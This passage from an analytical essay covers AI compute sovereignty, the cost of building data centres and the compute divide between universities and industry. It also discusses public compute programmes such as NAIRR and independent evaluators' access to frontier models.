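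Still, the clearest examples involve rivals of the United States or countries under sanctions, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to Kenya or Portugal. Most countries face a low or unknown chance of a very damaging interruption, and a sensible government might pay something to insure against it. How much it should pay depends on its relations with the supplier and on which services would stop.

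Having a data centre at home may also give a country little control over its compute. In *AI compute sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide control into three parts: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. They looked at nine cloud providers and found that whether a country appears to have "compute sovereignty" depends on which of these a government examines. For example, a US-run data centre in Poland is Polish only by territory.

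Projects that governments present as sovereign often have this mixture. More than three fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner. Four fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve a US company. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) argue that a government does not gain control just by having part of the AI supply chain on its territory or by being home to companies in it. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain but find only one on Swiss territory. In Vietnam, they find four positions on the territory and one held by Vietnamese firms.

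A government has some power over data centres on its own territory that it lacks over those it rents abroad. It can send inspectors, and it could require an audit before a developer trains a model there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further and argue that the countries that host AI data centres will shape who controls AI and which values it reflects. This is plausible for the United States, which hosts 72% of the compute. It is doubtful for a small host, because developers who dislike its rules can easily train their models elsewhere.

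Hawkins and colleagues point out that attracting data centres can make the supply of compute more secure, but that the centres also use energy, water and land, and that the people nearby bear the effects.

### The price of building

A country with cheap electricity might hope to pay for domestic compute by running data centres for foreign customers and keeping some of the capacity for itself. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, tested this idea for the World Bank with a trade model of 85 countries.

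The model starts from each country's cost of producing an hour of GPU time, including electricity, hardware and the building, and limits how much each country can supply. It then adds the costs of selling abroad. It treats network delay as a loss in transit, so the buyer pays for more GPU time than arrives. It treats distrust between two countries as a surcharge, which Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium.

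The cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20% between countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost and sells at a world price, so cheap electricity can reduce only a small part of the total. For example, a GPU-hour might cost $2.00 in a rich country and $1.75 in a country with cheap electricity. If foreign buyers distrust the cheaper country enough to treat its service as 15% more expensive, its effective price rises to $2.01 and it loses its price advantage.

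Expensive financing can also erase a country's cost advantage. Lokshin calculates that an operator whose cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than a large cloud company's pays about $0.29 more per GPU-hour. That is roughly four times the whole difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. It would cancel the 25-cent advantage in the example even if buyers trusted the country completely.

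Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has 5 megawatts of installed capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies, although their costs are mid-range. Lokshin concludes that the main constraint is institutional credibility, by which he means enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with the buyers' governments. The size of the trust effect depends on the surcharges he assumes. The finding that production costs vary little between countries is more robust, because it follows mainly from the world price of hardware.

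Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of individual data centres and also found that electricity prices matter less than people think. The most important factor in their model is how soon a site can start. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The two findings are reasonably consistent, because slow permits and unreliable grid connections are partly failures of the institutions that Lokshin has in mind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked Germany last, despite its wealth and strong courts, because its projects take longest.

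These results have mixed implications for premise 3. They weaken the case that poor countries can close the divide by selling cheap power, and they imply that home compute is most expensive where capital is most expensive. But they also imply that a rich country with costly electricity loses fairly little by building at home, as long as it can build quickly. Home compute is therefore cheapest as insurance for countries that already have good access to foreign compute.

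Countries that cannot afford to supply all their own compute can reduce the risk of depending on foreign suppliers in other ways. Brookings (2026), a US think tank, recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies what it depends on, spreads its purchases over several suppliers and requires technical standards that let it move work between them. This protects well against a price rise or a failure at one company, but less well against a US government decision if all the suppliers are American. A government worried about that would need a provider from another country, or at least enough machines of its own to keep essential services running.

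## The compute divide between universities and industry

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so even researchers in the country that hosts most of it may have little of it to use. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), an early attempt to measure this kind of divide, found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground in AI research while lower-ranked universities lost ground.

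### Firms, elite universities and the rest

Ahmed and Wahed studied how the rise of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) changed who published at AI conferences. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019, ten of them on AI and 47 on other subjects. They dated the rise of deep learning to 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Using trends at the 47 other conferences, they estimated how many papers each group would have published at the AI conferences without that breakthrough, and subtracted the estimate from the actual number.

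The table shows the differences, in papers per AI conference per year. The middle column counts a paper in full for every group with at least one author on it, and the last column divides each paper among its authors.

| Group | Whole papers | Papers divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6.1 |
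| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Most of the growth in firms' papers came from work with universities. Joint papers rose by about 41 per conference per year, while papers by firms alone rose by only 8. The increase in joint papers was about six times as large with the top 50 universities as with those ranked 301–500.

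Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence partly to compute. But deep learning also made large datasets and trained specialists more valuable, and firms were hiring specialists away from universities. The comparison with other conferences does not separate these effects from the effect of compute. For evidence on compute, they compared the words in abstracts at one large AI conference. Lower-ranked universities wrote less about GPUs and more about computational cost and older methods. Either a shortage of GPUs or a shortage of people who knew deep learning would explain this pattern.

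### Who trains the largest models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compares academia as a whole with industry. It starts with 650 notable models (highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task) and focuses on the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of the same period. Academic labs produced about 65% of these compute-intensive models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry teams working alone produced about 81% in 2022.

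The gap was widest for large models that learn from unlabelled data, such as language models. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) released in 2022, industry alone made 16 and academia alone made one. The largest model of this kind from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, was a protein model trained on supercomputers at a US national laboratory. It still used less than 1% as much compute as industry's largest model.

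Industry's lead has since become very large. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and one from academia alone. This count covers notable models of every size, so it does not continue the series that fell from 65% to 10%. Epoch AI selects the models by hand and does not try to include every one, but selection is unlikely to explain a ratio of 87 to one.

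Besiroglu and colleagues also examined ordinary research papers. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. The sample size is unclear because the chart's caption refers to 2,333 papers, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519. The researchers could work out the training compute of 109 models from that random sample.

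Besiroglu and colleagues' broadest evidence comes from about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. A 10% rise in compute-related words in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. The link was stronger in language research, with a 2.76% fall for language modelling. However, they chose the words from abstracts about very large models, and the list includes "GPT", the name of a family of OpenAI models. Some of these words may therefore reflect how companies write about their work as well as how much compute they use. They report that the general pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list.

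### Who publishes code

The companies that train most of the large models might still share enough for others to check those models. To compare openness in universities and industry, Besiroglu and colleagues looked at whether NeurIPS papers came with code. They mention 565 papers in the text and 519 in a chart caption, but their result is based on the 94 papers in the sample of 565 that presented new models. Researchers released the code for 69 of those 94.

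All-academic teams released code 81.4% of the time, which is odds of about 4.4 to 1. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, the researchers estimated that the odds for an all-industry team were 0.22 times as high. That gives odds of about 0.96 to 1, or a release rate of 49%.

The paper describes industry teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but 32 is the gap in percentage points between 81% and 49%. The relative difference is about 40%. The estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.9 for the multiplier, or an industry rate between 19% and 80%. Industry was probably less open, but a sample of 94 papers is too small to show by how much.

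### Does academia contribute less?

Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that academia will contribute less to compute-heavy research and that powerful models will get less independent scrutiny. The two conclusions need separate evidence, because a university can examine a model it could not have trained.

Academia's small part in training large models is well documented, but the reason is less certain because the data are correlational. Besiroglu and colleagues name funding, engineering staff and access to clusters as causes. They also acknowledge that academic research is more varied and often doesn't need much compute. A small improvement to a well-studied method may be worth millions to a company even if it is of little interest to a professor.

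A survey by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), reported in *Resource Democratization*, is the best evidence against compute being the main obstacle to AI research. In 2022 they asked more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them academics, what limited their work. For their most significant project, 90% rated specialised knowledge or talent as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Academics and industry researchers also reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project.

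That similarity is compatible with the fivefold hardware gap at NeurIPS, since an hour on an old GPU provides far less computation than an hour on a new one. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used cheaper, slower chips. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. The survey may miss the projects that matter most here, because researchers who assume that they can't train a large language model will never start one, and so have no abandoned project to report. It also took place before the release of ChatGPT drew so many researchers to large language models.

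*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Such papers grew from 2% to 35% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences. Counted by senior author, academia produced most of this published research, with 4,851 papers to industry's 1,425.

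But only 13% of the papers were mainly about pre-training, the initial large-scale training of a model. Most dealt with adapting or running existing models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs and the mean was 46, so a few projects must have used a great many. Academics have therefore lost most of their role in creating these models, though they still play a large part in studying them.

Hao and colleagues found no strong link between computing resources and whether a team was academic or industrial, but this is limited evidence against a divide. Only about 17% of papers stated how many GPUs they used, and when the researchers compared papers with survey answers from authors, 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated. The researchers also classified each paper by its senior author's first-listed institution, so a paper that a professor wrote with Google staff using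 Google's machines could count as academic. When they measured total computing power instead of the number of GPUs, industry dominated the top of the range.

More computing power was also associated with more papers and citations, though well-equipped institutions have other advantages, such as reputation. The evidence that compute helps papers get accepted is weaker. The summary on the project's page, *Chasing Compute*, links more compute to higher acceptance rates, while the paper's abstract mentions citations instead. ICLR was the only conference that published its rejected papers, and its accepted and rejected papers had used very similar amounts of compute.

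### Do powerful models get less scrutiny?

Besiroglu and colleagues accept that companies have an incentive to scrutinize their own models, since finding a flaw can lead to a better product. But they argue that customers cannot easily judge the risks of AI, some harms fall on society at large, and careful testing can make a company lose its lead. Academics are independent of the product and have more reason to publish its flaws. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. One of its authors at Google reportedly lost her job afterwards, and tenure at a university would have given her more protection.

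If companies make most of the powerful models and share less about them, outsiders will find it harder to test those models. This reasoning is plausible, but Besiroglu and colleagues measured only code release across new models of all kinds. They did not count independent evaluations or the flaws that evaluators found, so they could not show that scrutiny had fallen.

Academics also appear to study industry's models closely when they can get them. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. BERT is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. In Hao and colleagues' sample, the most widely used model family was Meta's Llama, which is also open-weight.

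Falling prices also help universities. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. At those prices, the cost of a study that asks a model 10,000 such questions would have fallen from $3,000 to $4, which almost any university department can afford.

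A researcher who pays to send questions to a closed model can count its wrong answers but can't examine its weights. With an open-weight model, the researcher can look for the internal causes of an error and retrain the model to see whether the error goes away. To find out whether part of the original training data caused the error, the researcher may have to train the model again without that part, which takes the data and a great deal of compute. Falling prices make these experiments cheaper, but they don't give researchers access to a closed model's weights. The best models also keep improving, and according to Stanford HAI the compute used to train notable models has continued to rise.

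The 2026 position paper *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also disputes that cheaper hardware or occasional cloud credits will solve the problem on their own. It argues that concentrated compute affects which questions researchers ask and which results they can reproduce. Its proposals include benchmarks for research with little compute, simple low-cost baselines in every paper, and standard reporting of compute and energy. Standard reporting should be fairly easy to adopt, since Hao and colleagues found that conferences tend to get more complete information when they require authors to report their hardware.

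The concern about scrutiny is strongest for closed models. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 only through an interface they controlled, and withheld the training code of 80. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or contest such systems. They advise universities to concentrate on judging the quality and origins of research rather than compete with companies at the frontier. That work still requires some access to the systems.

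### Public compute and open science

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend public compute, open science, structured access and outside auditing as remedies. They want public compute to go first to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally), safety, and models for neglected tropical diseases or languages with little training data.

The main US programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states by September 2026. That month the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million award to set up and run an operations centre. The operations centre will coordinate the organisations that supply the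 resources, run a single portal and train users.

The award is $7 million a year and pays mainly for organisation and support, so it will not by itself give universities many more accelerators. The support partly addresses Gelles and colleagues' objection that subsidised compute may do little, or even widen inequalities, where people and data are scarce. The programme's legal position is less settled than its funding. GovExec (2026) describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, but MeriTalk reports that it still lacked permanent status and that senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it formally.

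NAIRR also depends on more than 25 private partners, including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. This matters little for a biologist modeling proteins, but it could be awkward for a team studying the safety of a partner's products.

Open science has probably done more than public compute to keep academics involved, if the popularity of Llama is a guide. Researchers who start from an open-weight model do not have to pay for the original training run. But companies provide many of these models and can stop when their interests change, a problem that publicly supported models avoid. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of BigScience, a 2021–2022 open research project supported by a French public computing organisation. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI provides another example, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that the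 two models have comparable results on several benchmarks and attributes this to careful data selection. So a small model can sometimes compete, but researchers who study it will not discover the particular faults of Grok 4.

### Access to closed models

Structured access lets outsiders study a model under set conditions without receiving a copy of it. OpenAI ran such a programme for GPT-3, and Meta ran one for its OPT-175B model. Structured access requires little compute from universities, but the developer decides who gets access and what they may do. Besiroglu and colleagues warn that this could favour researchers who are already well connected, and they recommend common rules for all developers.

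Outside auditing, in which an independent body checks a developer's claims about its systems, has advanced quickly since 2024. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models to test. In October 2026, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but it cannot veto METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

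In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. None of these evaluators is a university. Independent scrutiny of the most powerful models is therefore growing in some respects, although academia has little part in it.

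*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's first results under the new arrangement. METR's staff saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations. In ordinary academic research, a sceptical reader could examine the data and try to reproduce the result.

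A university needs the company's permission to see the evidence, so more GPUs would not help with this problem. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that NAIRR could develop a standard protocol for structured access. University researchers could then apply under published rules instead of relying on private agreements. Companies would still have to take part, either by choice or because a law required it.
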